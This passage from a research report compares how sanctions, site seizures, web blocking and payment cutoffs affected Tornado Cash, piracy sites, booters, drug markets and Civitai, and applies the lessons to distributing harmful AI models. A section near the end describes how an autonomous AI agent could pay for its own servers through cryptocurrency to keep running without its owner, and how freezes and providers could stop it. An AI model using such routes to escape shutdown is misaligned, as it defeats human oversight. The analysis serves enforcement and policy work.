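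The three studies seem to contradict one another on pool balances. Brownworth and colleagues found that average balances after the sanctions were higher than before in every pool but the largest. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools lost over two thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking after the delisting. The shares that Liu and colleagues report imply a 35% fall over the sanctions period, from about 221,000 ether to 144,000. Bitquery's quarterly figures for the same four pools help resolve the apparent contradiction.

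| Quarter | Deposits | Ether deposited | Ether held at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2022 | 22,498 | 609,614 | 213,623 |
| July–September 2022 (sanctions begin) | 12,245 | 214,651 | 87,962 |
| October–December 2022 | 3,004 | 63,200 | 100,862 |
| October–December 2023 | 4,207 | 97,158 | 128,167 |
| January–March 2025 (sanctions end) | 4,398 | 61,573 | 146,048 |
| April–June 2025 | 9,520 | 195,035 | 153,816 |
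| October–December 2025 | 17,488 | 323,238 | 316,375 |
| April–June 2026 | 13,260 | 174,869 | 232,024 |

More than half the ether left the pools in the first weeks, and some of it slowly came back. The New York study compares averages, and its "before" average again includes the months when the pools were nearly empty. By Bitquery's figures, the average quarter-end balance barely changed, from about 120,000 ether between early 2020 and June 2022 to 113,000 between then and the end of 2023. But the balance at the end of 2023 was 40% lower than in June 2022.

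The result also depends on whether one counts deposits or ether. The 0.1-ether pool gained the most unclaimed deposits, about 1,540 on average, but they were worth only 154 ether. The 100-ether pool lost 43 deposits, worth 4,300 ether. As a result, the total fell by about 2,000 ether even though three of the four pools grew. The number of deposits among which a user could hide rose for small sums and fell slightly for large ones.

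Neither explanation makes the Zurich study's account of balances correct. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits for each pool in the study's own table leaves about 148,000 ether still on Ethereum in June 2025, close to the figures from Bitquery and the Birmingham study. A fall of two thirds from 200,000 ether would have left less than 70,000.

The Birmingham figures also point to a difference between sanctioning a contract and sanctioning a person's wallet. They cover 170 sanctioned Ethereum addresses, including those of Tornado Cash. The addresses outside Tornado Cash held about 279,000 ether when the Treasury listed them and about 1,300 by March 2025, because people had moved their money to new addresses. An immutable contract can't move, so a blacklist entry for it stays accurate, but a model file has no fixed address to list.

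### What a before-and-after comparison cannot settle

All three studies compare the same mixer before and after the sanctions were announced, but other events around that time could also have affected the results. Dutch authorities arrested one of the developers four days after the announcement. In September 2022 Ethereum replaced its method of adding blocks, which also changed the role of builders. In November the exchange FTX collapsed, and the Treasury reissued its sanctions "even as crypto melted down", in the words of Blockworks' *Tornado Cash Redesignation*. A fall in trading could itself have reduced use of the mixer.

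The market slump is unlikely to be the main cause. Bitquery's figures imply that the average price of ether had already fallen by more than 40% between late 2021 and the spring of 2022, while deposits rose by half to a record. But that record is a poor baseline, because thieves had just stolen $625 million from the Ronin Bridge, a service that connects two blockchains, and put hundreds of millions of it through the mixer.

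A similar mixer that the sanctions had not affected would make a better comparison, as Cristodaro and colleagues acknowledge, but none exists. Wu and Bear found that average daily transactions across all mixers on Ethereum's main network were 48% lower under the sanctions than before them. They think legal uncertainty scared people away from the whole sector, which would mean the sanctions affected the other mixers too.

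Displacement is also hard to measure, because the records do not show when a former Tornado Cash user turns up elsewhere under another address. Wu and Bear put the immediate fall in daily transactions on the original Tornado Cash at 97%. The gap between 97% and 48% hints that other tools took up part of the demand, but the two figures cover different periods, so they can't be used to calculate how much. The 48% also leaves out cheaper secondary networks, where nearly half of all mixing took place by 2025, so the net fall was probably smaller than 48%.

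Much of the remaining activity went to Railgun, whose share of mixer transactions on Ethereum's main network rose from 13% in 2022 to about 70% in 2025. Since 2023, Railgun has checked deposits against blacklists of stolen and sanctioned funds. Because users moved from an unscreened tool to a screened one, the result is better for the Treasury than the displacement alone suggests, though people probe the filter. Liu and colleagues traced money from Tornado Cash into Railgun and found that 75% of users who made several deposits there began with a small test.

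The records also cannot separate the effects of the different measures, because the website vanished, the network-access companies withdrew, relayers quit and Americans faced penalties all within about a week. Freshfields lawyers, in *OFAC redesignates Tornado Cash*, thought the loss of easy access through the website effectively shut the service down. Cristodaro and colleagues suspect that damage to the mixer's reputation kept newcomers away more than any technical barrier did.

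### Use since the delisting

Removing the sanctions gives a second test, but the Zurich study is inconsistent about the result. According to its abstract, activity "partially recovered", while according to its body, activity never rebounded on any of the three blockchains. The abstract is more accurate for Ethereum. Bitquery found that deposits rose by 69% in April 2025, the first full month after the delisting, and the number of wallets making deposits rose by 134%. Weekly deposits rose from about 340 in the first quarter to 730 in the second. This rise is easy to miss on a chart scaled to include the peaks of 2022.

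Use of Tornado Cash fell when the sanctions began and rose when they ended, and a market slump would not explain both changes. The rise also suggests that fear of penalties caused much of the earlier fall, since copies of the code and the website had been available all along. But ending the sanctions let companies serve the mixer again, so easier access may explain part of the rise.

Tornado Cash received 11,419 deposits in July 2026, its busiest month ever. Nearly two thirds of them were for 0.1 ether, and these made up 0.6% of the money deposited. Bitquery estimates that about a third fewer people use the mixer than before the sanctions, although the estimate is based on wallets, which are only a proxy for people. The 100 largest depositors supply 42% of the ether, up from 24%, and twenty relayers handle four fifths of the withdrawals.

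A few depositors were largely responsible for the record balances of late 2025. Bitquery describes sixteen new wallets that began depositing within three hours of one another on 5 November 2025, the largest day in the mixer's history. DL News' *Tornado Cash volumes hit record high* reported that at least 21 addresses tied to PulseX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had moved more than 116,000 ether into the mixer, roughly a third of its deposits. Bitquery and DL News are probably describing much of the same money. Thieves also remain prominent depositors. On 23 July 2026, one hacker accounted for $44 million of about $57 million in deposits, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says*.

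The next large outflow followed a security warning and was unrelated to the law. On 6 December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the network's development, warned that rapid AI-driven advances had made the mathematics behind the mixer's proofs insecure. A well-funded attacker might soon be able to forge a proof and take other people's deposits. Within about a day, users withdrew $28.5 million of just over $460 million (Harrison, 2026, *Tornado Cash users withdraw $28M of ETH since BN256 cryptography warning*). It was the largest sustained outflow since the 2022 sanctions. Because nobody can repair the contracts, the foundation could only advise users to withdraw their money.

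## What happened when websites and criminal services were blocked or seized

The Tornado Cash studies could only compare the mixer with its own past. Researchers who study blocked websites and seized criminal services often have a better comparison, because a court order or a police raid affects some people, sites or countries much more than others. Economists call this a natural experiment. The basic calculation is:

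effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the comparison group)

In November 2014, British internet providers began blocking 53 piracy sites. People who had visited those sites more than 50 times a month then increased their use of paid streaming services such as Netflix from 1.0 to 3.2 visits a month. People who had hardly used the sites also increased theirs, from 1.5 to 2.2, presumably because streaming was becoming popular anyway. If both groups would have changed by the same amount without the blocks, the blocks explain about 1.5 of the heavy users' 2.2 extra visits. Researchers can partly test this assumption by checking whether the two groups' streaming use changed by similar amounts before the blocks.

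### One blocked site or fifty-three

These figures come from *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020), which covers three rounds of blocking. Each time, British courts ordered six internet providers with 98% of the market to block the sites. The orders applied to nearly everyone, so the researchers compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users. Their data came from a company that pays volunteers to let it record their browsing. The 2014 round included 24,620 volunteers.

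| Date of blocks | Sites blocked | Fall in visits to those sites | Effect on affected users' visits to paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | 1 (The Pirate Bay) | 80–95% | No lasting increase |
| November 2013 | 19 | 80–90% | 8% increase |
| November 2014 | 53 | 88% | 7–12% increase |

After the 2012 block, users of The Pirate Bay went to other piracy sites or used virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. Danaher and colleagues conclude that blocking a single site does not curb piracy, but their averages don't fully support this. The heaviest users cut their visits to The Pirate Bay from 231 a month to 12, while their visits to other torrent sites (sites for finding BitTorrent files) rose only from 80 to 103. Even allowing for a general decline in piracy that summer, the other torrent sites replaced only about a fifth of the lost visits.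 Either these people pirated less, or the count missed some of their piracy, such as downloading more files per visit.

The three rounds differed in the lawful services available as well as in the number of sites blocked. Netflix had opened in Britain only four months before the 2012 block, so pirates had fewer alternatives then than in 2013 or 2014.

The 2013 results may help explain why the larger rounds worked. Danaher and colleagues infer that the blocks worked by making films harder to find. Some piracy sites store films, while others only link to them. After the blocks, which covered several popular link sites, visits to unblocked storage sites also fell, but visits to unblocked torrent sites, which don't depend on those links, did not. If the blocks had mainly frightened people, visits to both should have fallen.

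The size of the fall in piracy is less certain. Smith, in *Website Blocking Revisited*, put it at 22% among users affected by the 2014 blocks. But Danaher and colleagues, who include Smith, later found that heavy users' visits to the sites that stayed open had already been falling beforehand, and they made no claim about the size of that part of the effect. They also followed users for only three months after each round. (The film studios' trade association gives money to the research programme behind the study, though the researchers say it had no control over the work.)

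Danaher and colleagues also compare blocks with shutdowns that remove the files. Megaupload stored more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material, and its closure raised digital revenue from Hollywood films by 6.5% to 8.5%. The closure of Kino.to, a popular German link site, did not increase lawful viewing, and new link sites soon replaced it. They needed only a new list of links, whereas replacing Megaupload would have meant finding and uploading a vast collection again.

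### Attack-for-hire services

A denial-of-service attack floods a computer with so much traffic that ordinary users can't get through. Websites called booters sell these attacks for roughly $10 to $20 a month. Their customers are often teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school exam, and few of them have much technical skill.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used decoy computers, which attackers try to relay traffic through, to count attacks. It estimated how many attacks to expect each week from the long-term trend and the time of year, then looked for periods when the count fell well below that number. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to two later rounds of seizures, using four separate sets of attack records.

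| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its section for booters, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | At least 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| The FBI seizes 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks | Vu and colleagues |
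| The FBI seizes 13 web addresses, May 2023 | No clear fall | – | Vu and colleagues |

Seizing many booters at once suppressed attacks for longer than seizing the biggest one. The longest fall in attacks lasted 13 weeks and followed the closure of a marketplace and discussion board where customers found and compared services. This fits the British finding about link sites, but the closure may not account for all 13 weeks, because police in 13 countries arrested 34 people in a campaign against booter customers in the middle of that period.

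Collier and colleagues identified the falls in the data before matching them to events, which makes a chance match more likely. Differences between countries give some reassurance that the matches were not chance. The December 2018 seizures had almost no effect on attacks against French targets, probably because many French users relied on French-language services that the FBI had not seized. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but rose by 146% in the Netherlands. The researchers think customers were taking revenge on the Netherlands because its police had led the operation.

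*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) analyzed traffic from two internet providers and a major exchange point, where networks connect. It also found only a temporary reduction after December 2018, and one seized booter soon returned under a new web address.

Later, it became normal for seized booters to return. Of the 48 that lost their addresses in December 2022, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, and the other 23 stayed closed. In May 2023 the FBI seized 11 booters, nine of which it had already seized once, and all 11 came back after a median of 42 hours. Some operators kept spare addresses ready. Others needed only a couple of hours to get a newly registered address working, compared with eight hours the first time.

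Vu and colleagues estimate that when seized booters returned at new web addresses, those addresses drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones, even though most had nearly the same name. Three quarters of the visitors to the seized sites tried only one of them, so many customers may have known of only one service. But attacks returned to their earlier level within weeks. The two largest surviving booters, which had escaped both rounds of seizures and accounted for more than half of all the attacks that booters reported, didn't grow to fill the gap. The researchers attribute the recovery to new, smaller services.

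Even the six-week fall may overstate the effect of the seizures. Attacks often drop around Christmas, and two of the four sets of records also show a significant fall in December 2021, when police seized nothing. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit.

The case for repeating seizures is weak so far. By September 2023 the seized booters and their replacements together drew only about 4,000 visits a day, compared with more than 20,000 before the first round. Repetition may therefore have weakened the individual businesses, but it did not measurably reduce attacks. The first round had probably removed the least committed operators, and those who remained had learned how to recover. Vu and colleagues suggest that dispersing them might take more rounds, but two rounds are too few to test this.

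Police also tried to make customers distrust the replacements. Before the first round, Britain's National Crime Agency set up realistic fake booters and warned people who signed up. These sites received 7,001 visits in two months, and nearly all the interest had gone about a week after it peaked. But users of Hack Forums began warning one another about traps. Some operators lost their nerve, and one offered his booter's source code for sale. These effects are real but hard to separate from those of the seizures and arrests.

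### Drug markets on hidden websites

Drug markets on the dark web, the part of the internet reached through software that hides users' location, recover in much the same way. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) used Bitcoin records to follow 31 large markets from 2013 to 2019. Police raids and dishonest operators abruptly closed 24 of them. Total trade fell only briefly after each closure, because users quickly moved to other markets.

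The best-known attempt to prevent such moves came in July 2017, when police closed AlphaBay, the leading market, while Dutch police secretly controlled a smaller one called Hansa. According to the University of Sydney's *A distributed resilience among darknet markets* (2017), Hansa's sales more than doubled the following week, and then police closed it too. They wanted customers to suspect that any replacement might also be a trap. Total trade fell at first, but people eventually moved to other markets.

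Sellers have since found a way to keep buyers' trust when a market closes. Archetyp, a market that went offline in June 2025, had encouraged new sellers to post messages signed with a private cryptographic key, so that buyers could check that a seller was the same person they had dealt with elsewhere. *An archetypal drug market*, by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, reports that trade recovered faster after Archetyp closed than after earlier closures.

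Arresting sellers may do more than seizing sites. TRM Labs' *Deposits to Western DNMs fall by a third* describes an unusually large decline across Western markets after police announced in April 2023 that they had seized Monopoly Market, a fairly obscure site that had already been offline for 16 months. TRM Labs, which sells blockchain-tracing tools, suggests that police had caught sellers who also traded on other markets, so the arrests reduced sales there. That explanation is plausible, but a single case can't confirm it.

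### Hydra, Tornado Cash and Garantex

In January 2023 the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis compared three services that the US Treasury had sanctioned the previous year. Hydra was a Russian-language drug market that handled about 80% of dark-web trade. After German police seized its servers, its income fell to zero, according to FXStreet's *Sanctions couldn't 'pull the plug' on Tornado Cash*. Deposits to Tornado Cash fell by 68% in the 30 days after the sanctions. Average monthly deposits to Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange, more than doubled, according to Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*.

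FXStreet describes the Hydra seizure as a result of the sanctions, but CryptoSlate's *Sanctions caused cybercriminals to lose $15M in potential revenue in 2 months* places the seizure before the sanctions on the same day, 5 April 2022. The fall to zero is therefore evidence of what seizing servers can do, and little evidence about sanctions. Garantex also had an operator and computers that someone could have seized. But it was in Russia, and Fortune's *Tornado Cash and the future of U.S. crypto sanctions* (2023) notes that neither the Russian government nor the exchange's customers cared about American sanctions. In this case, American sanctions had more effect on a program with no operator than on a company with a friendly government.

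The figure for Hydra also doesn't count trade that moved to other markets. Average daily revenue across all dark-web markets fell 89%, from $4.2 million just before the closure to $447,000 immediately after it, according to The Record's *Darknet market revenue plummeted to $1.3 billion in 2022*. Replacements appeared quickly, and Crystal Intelligence's *Bitcoin & Darknet 2022* (2022) found that by May three of them had 94% of the remaining trade.

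The drug trade appears to have recovered only partly after Hydra closed. The Record, again drawing on Chainalysis, reports that drug markets regained only part of their revenue in the second half of 2022. *Eight Months After Hydra Shutdown* reports that twelve new Russian-language markets took in about 24% more in five months than Hydra had between January 2022 and its closure, a period of only a little over three months. Hydra received just over $400 million, or about $4.2 million a day, while its successors received roughly $500 million, or about $3.3 million a day. Measured by daily revenue, the new markets took in about a fifth less than Hydra, which is largely consistent with The Record's account.

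Some of the missing trade had probably moved outside what blockchain records cover. Flashpoint's *Crypto Cashouts and Closures* reports that dealers moved to shops on the messaging app Telegram or sold drugs offline. Almost a year after the seizure, no successor had matched Hydra's range or reputation. Hydra's closure seems to have had a longer effect than any of the booter seizures, perhaps because Hydra had held most of the trade and its customers had no established rival to move to.

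### Sites that distribute or run AI models

The closest AI equivalent to a booter is a subscription service that runs a stripped model for people who couldn't run one themselves. It needs a web address and servers, and most of its customers probably have little technical skill. If such services behave like booters, an operator who loses only the address will be back within a day or two with far fewer customers, while rivals will bring total use back to its earlier level within weeks. Seizing the servers should do more damage, especially if one service dominates the market, as Hydra did. Enforcers could also target the directories and forums where customers find these services, since evidence from piracy and Hack Forums suggests making services harder to find reduces use.

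Wholesalers are another promising target. Some booters resell attacks that a larger booter carries out for them, and Collier and colleagues think the Webstresser seizure disrupted several smaller sites that resold its attacks. In the records that Vu and colleagues collected, ten seized booters had received 97% of the automated requests of the kind resellers use. Many AI apps similarly send their users' requests to an inference provider. If the provider refuses to serve a harmful model, every app that gets the model from that provider loses access at once, at least until it finds another provider.

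Model repositories resemble Megaupload in that they store files rather than just link to them. But Megaupload's collection was huge and varied, while even the largest open-weight models take up only a terabyte or two, so a removed model is easy to upload again. Removing one model from one repository is therefore more like closing Kino.to. Removing it from all the main repositories on the same day should work better, for the same reason that blocking 53 piracy sites did more than blocking one.

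Acting early matters more against model downloads than against booters. A booter's customers have to return for each new attack, so a six-week disruption affects even regular customers. Removing a model months after its release affects only people who haven't yet downloaded it.

Distrust of replacements should also affect hosted services more than files. A customer of an unknown AI service sends it money and private requests, and the operator could be a thief or the police. A downloaded file is easier to check, because users who know the original's checksum (a short code calculated from the file's contents) can confirm that a copy from an unfamiliar site is identical, much as Archetyp's buyers could recognise a seller.

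The British blocks also benefited from Netflix, where pirates could watch many of the same films. People who use an open-weight model for ordinary writing or programming can likewise switch to one of many hosted models that do the same work. Someone who wants sexual images of a classmate has no lawful service to switch to, so they have more reason to keep searching.

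## What payment studies show about cutting off money

Operators of seized booters could often return within a day or two because a new web address is cheap and quick to get. A seller who can no longer take card payments usually needs much longer to recover. Researchers measured this in the early 2010s by buying goods advertised in spam emails and tracing which banks received the money. The AI model-sharing site Civitai lost its card payments in 2025, but the results were more mixed because anyone can download its models for free.

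### How a card payment works

When a customer pays $20 by card for an AI image app, the app's company, called the merchant, sends the card number and the price to its own bank. That bank uses a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to ask the customer's bank for approval. The customer's bank can check the amount, the available funds, the country and a code for the merchant's type of business. If it approves, it sets the $20 aside, and the money moves to the merchant's bank in a separate step, often about a day later.

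The merchant's bank is the hardest link to replace because it carries most of the risk. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) explain that if customers dispute their payments after a merchant disappears, the merchant's bank has to cover the refunds. The card network can also fine the bank for serving an illegal business, or stop it from offering merchant accounts.

Many banks therefore refuse whole categories of business, such as pornography and online pharmacies. A firm that accepts these "high-risk" merchants may charge 10% or more of each sale, while an ordinary shop might pay under 2%. The firm also commonly holds back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover later losses. Under a 180-day hold, a merchant with sales of $1 million a month could have $600,000 held back, and could lose all of it if its account were closed over a crime.

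### Test purchases from spammers

For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010. The links led to shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. The researchers attempted 120 purchases, and the 76 that received a bank's approval revealed which banks the merchants used. There were only 13, and three of them handled over 95% of the advertised goods, weighted by the amount of spam.

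Domain registration was also concentrated, with one registrar accounting for almost 40% of the advertised domains. But a seller could buy another domain for under a dollar and choose from thousands of hosting companies. The researchers could not find anyone willing to open a merchant account in less than five days, even among middlemen offering ready-made shell companies. During another four months of orders, many sellers changed banks, but only one bank was new to the list.

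Levchenko and colleagues could only predict that pressure on banks would work. McCoy's group, which included several of the same researchers, tested the prediction. Over about two years it placed 676 orders with 40 sales networks, and the 429 successful orders went through 30 banks.

During this period, brand owners began complaining to the card networks. A brand owner would buy a counterfeit and send the network the evidence. The network then identified the merchant's bank and told it to act or face fines. McCoy and colleagues obtained details of about 170 complaints. In nearly every case, the merchant account disappeared from their records within 30 days.

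Sellers also change accounts for other reasons, so the researchers compared accounts that had received complaints with those that had not. Each time an account fell out of use, they checked what happened the next time they tried to buy from the same seller.

| Next purchase from the seller | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
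|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints drove sellers away from their banks, but most pharmacies found new ones. Pharmacies were no more likely to stop taking payments after a complaint than without one. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop after a complaint, but this result rests on only six accounts. Some of these sellers may still have been trading and refused an order that looked like an investigator's.

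The sellers' messages support the result for software. From November 2011, one large software company complained about every network selling counterfeit software and pursued each new account the networks opened. One network told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a forum user soon wrote that all the others had closed too. But two had kept their banks by dropping the company's products and continuing to sell counterfeits of other brands. McCoy and colleagues conclude that complaints need to cover a whole market and continue without a break, because occasional ones mainly raise sellers' costs.

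Those costs could be considerable. Some pharmacies began asking new customers for identity documents to keep out investigators, and one advertiser reported that only about 10% of orders were now being completed. After Visa classed pharmacies as high-risk, the share of their sales recorded under a false business type rose from about 10% to nearly 70%. One software seller took payments through a Spanish car-rental agency's account. Others tried PayPal or Bitcoin, apparently without success. Park (2016) found in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* that payment pressure could also restrict booters and make accepting money riskier for them.

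None of this measured how many people used counterfeit software. Free pirated copies were still available on file-sharing networks, so the campaign could close the shops without making the programs hard to get.

### What changed at Civitai

Civitai is a site where people share models that generate images. Most are LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt a large image model to a particular style, character or person. Users can download them for free, or buy credits, called Buzz, to generate images on the site. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted more than 34,000 downloadable models designed to produce images of identifiable people. The great majority were on Civitai, and users had downloaded them more than 15 million times since late 2022.

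According to Civitai (2025), payment companies told it in January 2025 to remove sexual content entirely or lose their services. In April it tried to compromise by banning some kinds of sexual content. It also stopped paying creators for content showing real people and made this content harder to find, as the technology news site 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The compromise failed, and Civitai warned users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that they would soon be unable to pay by card. The card processor left a day early.

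That same week, Civitai banned models of real people, calling the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", 404 Media reported. Civitai also had to keep its earlier changes, because it believed that reversing them would immediately end its chances with other processors. The payment companies therefore kept their influence even after the site had lost its card payments, but they were not the only cause of the ban. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

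In October 2025 Civitai disclosed that the number of people buying Buzz had fallen 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. The site had stayed in business through gift cards and experiments with cryptocurrency. Use of its image generator may have fallen less than the number of buyers, because the site had urged members to buy annual memberships and bulk credit before the cut-off. The figure also excludes people who only download models.

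Card payments returned that month on a separate site, Civitai Green, which doesn't allow sexual content. On the main site, users could no longer spend free credit on sexual images. *Civitai alternative*, a marketing page by the competitor Sogni, states that sexual content moved to another site, civitai.red, in April 2026 and that users there can pay only in cryptocurrency. Civitai separated its sexual content from the part of the business that takes cards, although the payment companies had asked it to remove that content entirely. The separation inconvenienced many people who made lawful images.

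### What happened to the supply of models

Users began copying models of real people before Civitai banned the models. They organised on the chat service Discord in early May, when Civitai first indicated that payment companies were forcing it to change its rules. They later uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

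That is about 15% of the 34,000 models counted earlier. The other 85% may not all have disappeared, because some people may have put copies elsewhere or kept them on their own computers. The archivists may also have saved the most popular models first. The long public dispute with the payment companies gave several weeks' warning, whereas police usually seize a website without any.

A larger study suggests that the April changes had little effect on the supply of other models. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, collected 23,947 image models advertised for uses that the major sharing sites prohibit or restrict. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules, a batch of its models appeared on CivArchive, an index that links to copies stored on other sites. That batch made up nearly half of the harmful models added that month to the eight sites the study covered. The number of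 new harmful models on Civitai itself barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

The April event, which Wang and colleagues call a migration, was mostly copying, because a listing on CivArchive doesn't remove the original. They also found that about 12% of the harmful models were still available after their original host banned them. These figures provide little evidence about the later ban on models depicting real people, because only 935 of the models do so. Most of the rest produce sexual images or copyrighted characters. The monthly counts probably also omit models that Civitai deleted before the researchers searched the site.

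In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that activity had moved to 4chan, an anonymous message board. They analysed 282,154 comments from threads where people make sexual images of real people without consent. Mentions of models and other tools rose briefly in July and August 2025, and the researchers suggest that some sharing had moved there from Civitai. This is possible, but their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they cannot show how common such mentions were before it.

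The same threads show why losing a convenient site may still matter. People who couldn't make the images themselves rarely got them from volunteers. Users posted 17,702 requests for images, and only 62 received one. Medeiros and colleagues think this may encourage people to learn to make them or to pay for a commercial app.

Like the online pharmacies, such apps need a steady income from customers who mostly expect to pay by card. A test purchase costing a few tens of dollars could reveal an app's bank. If the earlier results apply to these apps, an isolated complaint would mostly make the app change banks, while a sustained campaign against all such apps might close many of them.

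Payment companies can also pressure the sites that a blocked site's users might move to. In July 2025 Tensor.Art, a rival of Civitai, temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models because of such pressure, as 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025). A site that doesn't need card payments has less reason to comply.

Money may matter more for making new models than for keeping old ones in use. Civitai let users post bounties, which are rewards for making a model to order. According to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), most bounties asked for LoRAs, which others can keep using after one person has paid. Wang and colleagues found one group that had published 668 models to advertise its custom work and completed 914 paid commissions. Some of these people would probably make fewer models without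 such payments. But a LoRA can be trained on as few as 20 images with a modest computer, so hobbyists can still make them without being paid.

### Cryptocurrency and frozen stablecoins

Card companies play no part in a payment between two cryptocurrency wallets. The spam sellers of 2012 could not survive on Bitcoin, but Civitai kept almost half its paying customers through cryptocurrency and gift cards combined. This suggests that cryptocurrency can now keep a popular service in business, though it is still much less convenient for customers than cards.

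With stablecoins, a company can again refuse a payment. The company that issues them usually keeps dollars or similar assets in reserve and records everyone's balance in a smart contract. Major issuers build a blacklist into the contract, which rejects any transfer from an address on the list. The issuer can add an address with a single transaction. The owner still appears to hold the tokens but can't spend them or exchange them for dollars. The issuer of USDC froze the tokens in Tornado Cash's pool this way in 2022.

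A stablecoin's issuer can freeze it without the owner's password or the cooperation of the network's computers, so freezing works even when nobody knows who the owner is. But the issuer must know the right address and act before the money moves. Ether and the dollar token DAI have no issuer that can freeze them. If an app takes in $1,000 a day in stablecoins and converts them to ether every evening, the issuer can freeze at most $1,000, even if the app has been running for a year.

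### An agent that pays for its own computing

An AI agent that rents its own server is usually a buyer, so different companies can cut it off. If it pays with a card its owner supplied, the issuing bank can cancel the card, and the bank's records lead back to the owner. An agent meant to keep running without its owner would more likely use cryptocurrency. It would then need a funded wallet and a computing provider, plus an exchange if the provider takes only ordinary currency.

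A wallet is essentially a secret number that authorises payments from an address. A program can create one instantly without giving a name, and nobody can close it. A stablecoin's issuer can still freeze any of its coins the wallet holds, and a company that keeps the secret number for the agent can refuse to make payments.

An agent has no identity papers to show an exchange, so a person has to open the account, or the agent has to use somebody else's details. The exchange can later close the account and tell investigators who opened it. If a server provider accepts cryptocurrency directly, the agent avoids this check, but the provider can still switch off the server.

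How quickly a payment measure stops an agent depends on its savings:

months left = money available ÷ (monthly costs − monthly income)

For example, an agent with $600 in its wallet, monthly costs of $200 and monthly income of $100 can run for six months. If customers can no longer pay it, the agent can still run for three months. If the issuer freezes the $600, the agent will probably stop when the next bill is due, unless it has another wallet or has paid the provider in advance. The provider can stop the agent at once.

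Payment measures are therefore slow in an emergency, but payment records can help investigators find the machine an agent runs on. If they know the agent's wallet, the public ledger shows which addresses the wallet has paid. One of them may belong to a computing provider, which can match the payment to a customer's account and shut down the server. An agent that runs on its owner's own computer, or on machines it has hijacked, leaves no such payments to trace because it doesn't pay for computing.

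## What courts and legislatures hold developers and service providers liable for

Banks dropped the spam sellers because card networks could fine the banks for keeping such customers. A company that faces no penalty has much less reason to turn business away, so pressure on intermediaries depends partly on when courts would hold them responsible for what their customers do. Liability for harm may also change what developers release next.

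US courts have mostly looked at whether anyone still controls the software and whether its supplier intended people to misuse it. The European Union relies more on what a supplier could have foreseen. Under either approach, a company that sells access to a harmful model is much more exposed to liability than a volunteer who uploads one.

### Why the Tornado Cash pools were not property

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury over its sanctions on the mixer. One had used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. The users lost in a Texas district court in August 2023. After that ruling, most block builders began refusing the mixer's transactions. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed the ruling in November 2024. Its opinion, *Van Loon v. TREA* (Willett, 2024), depends on the meaning of "property" in a 1977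 law.

That law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Treasury therefore had to show that a foreign person or organisation had an interest in some property. Judge Willett considered only whether the mixer's pools were property. The district judge had given weight to the Treasury's definition of the word, but in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves.

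Willett reasoned that property, in ordinary usage, is something a person can own, and that an owner can keep others from using it. In 2020, more than 1,100 people took part in a procedure that permanently removed the developers' control over at least 20 contracts, including the pools. After that, nobody could keep anyone from using them. Willett added that the sanctions did not even stop the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their deposits.

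The Treasury also relied on its regulations, which count contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever" as property. The district judge had compared a pool to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer that anyone can accept. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, unplug it or withdraw the offer. He reasoned that a contract needs two parties, and a person who uses a pool deals only with code. He also read "service" as meaning human effort, so he considered the pools tools that somebody might use to provide a service.

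The opinion can be criticised for treating the pools separately from the rest of Tornado Cash, much of which people could still change. One changeable contract kept a register of relayers, who had to lock up some TORN, the mixer's voting token, to join. On most relayed withdrawals, the register collected a fee and paid it to TORN holders who had locked their tokens in another changeable contract, used for voting. In the opinion's simplified example, the network, the relayer and the token holders each take 1 ether, so a user who deposited 100 ether receives 97. More traffic through the pools therefore meant more income for the token holders. The district judge had thought this gave the organisation behind the mixer an interest in the pools.

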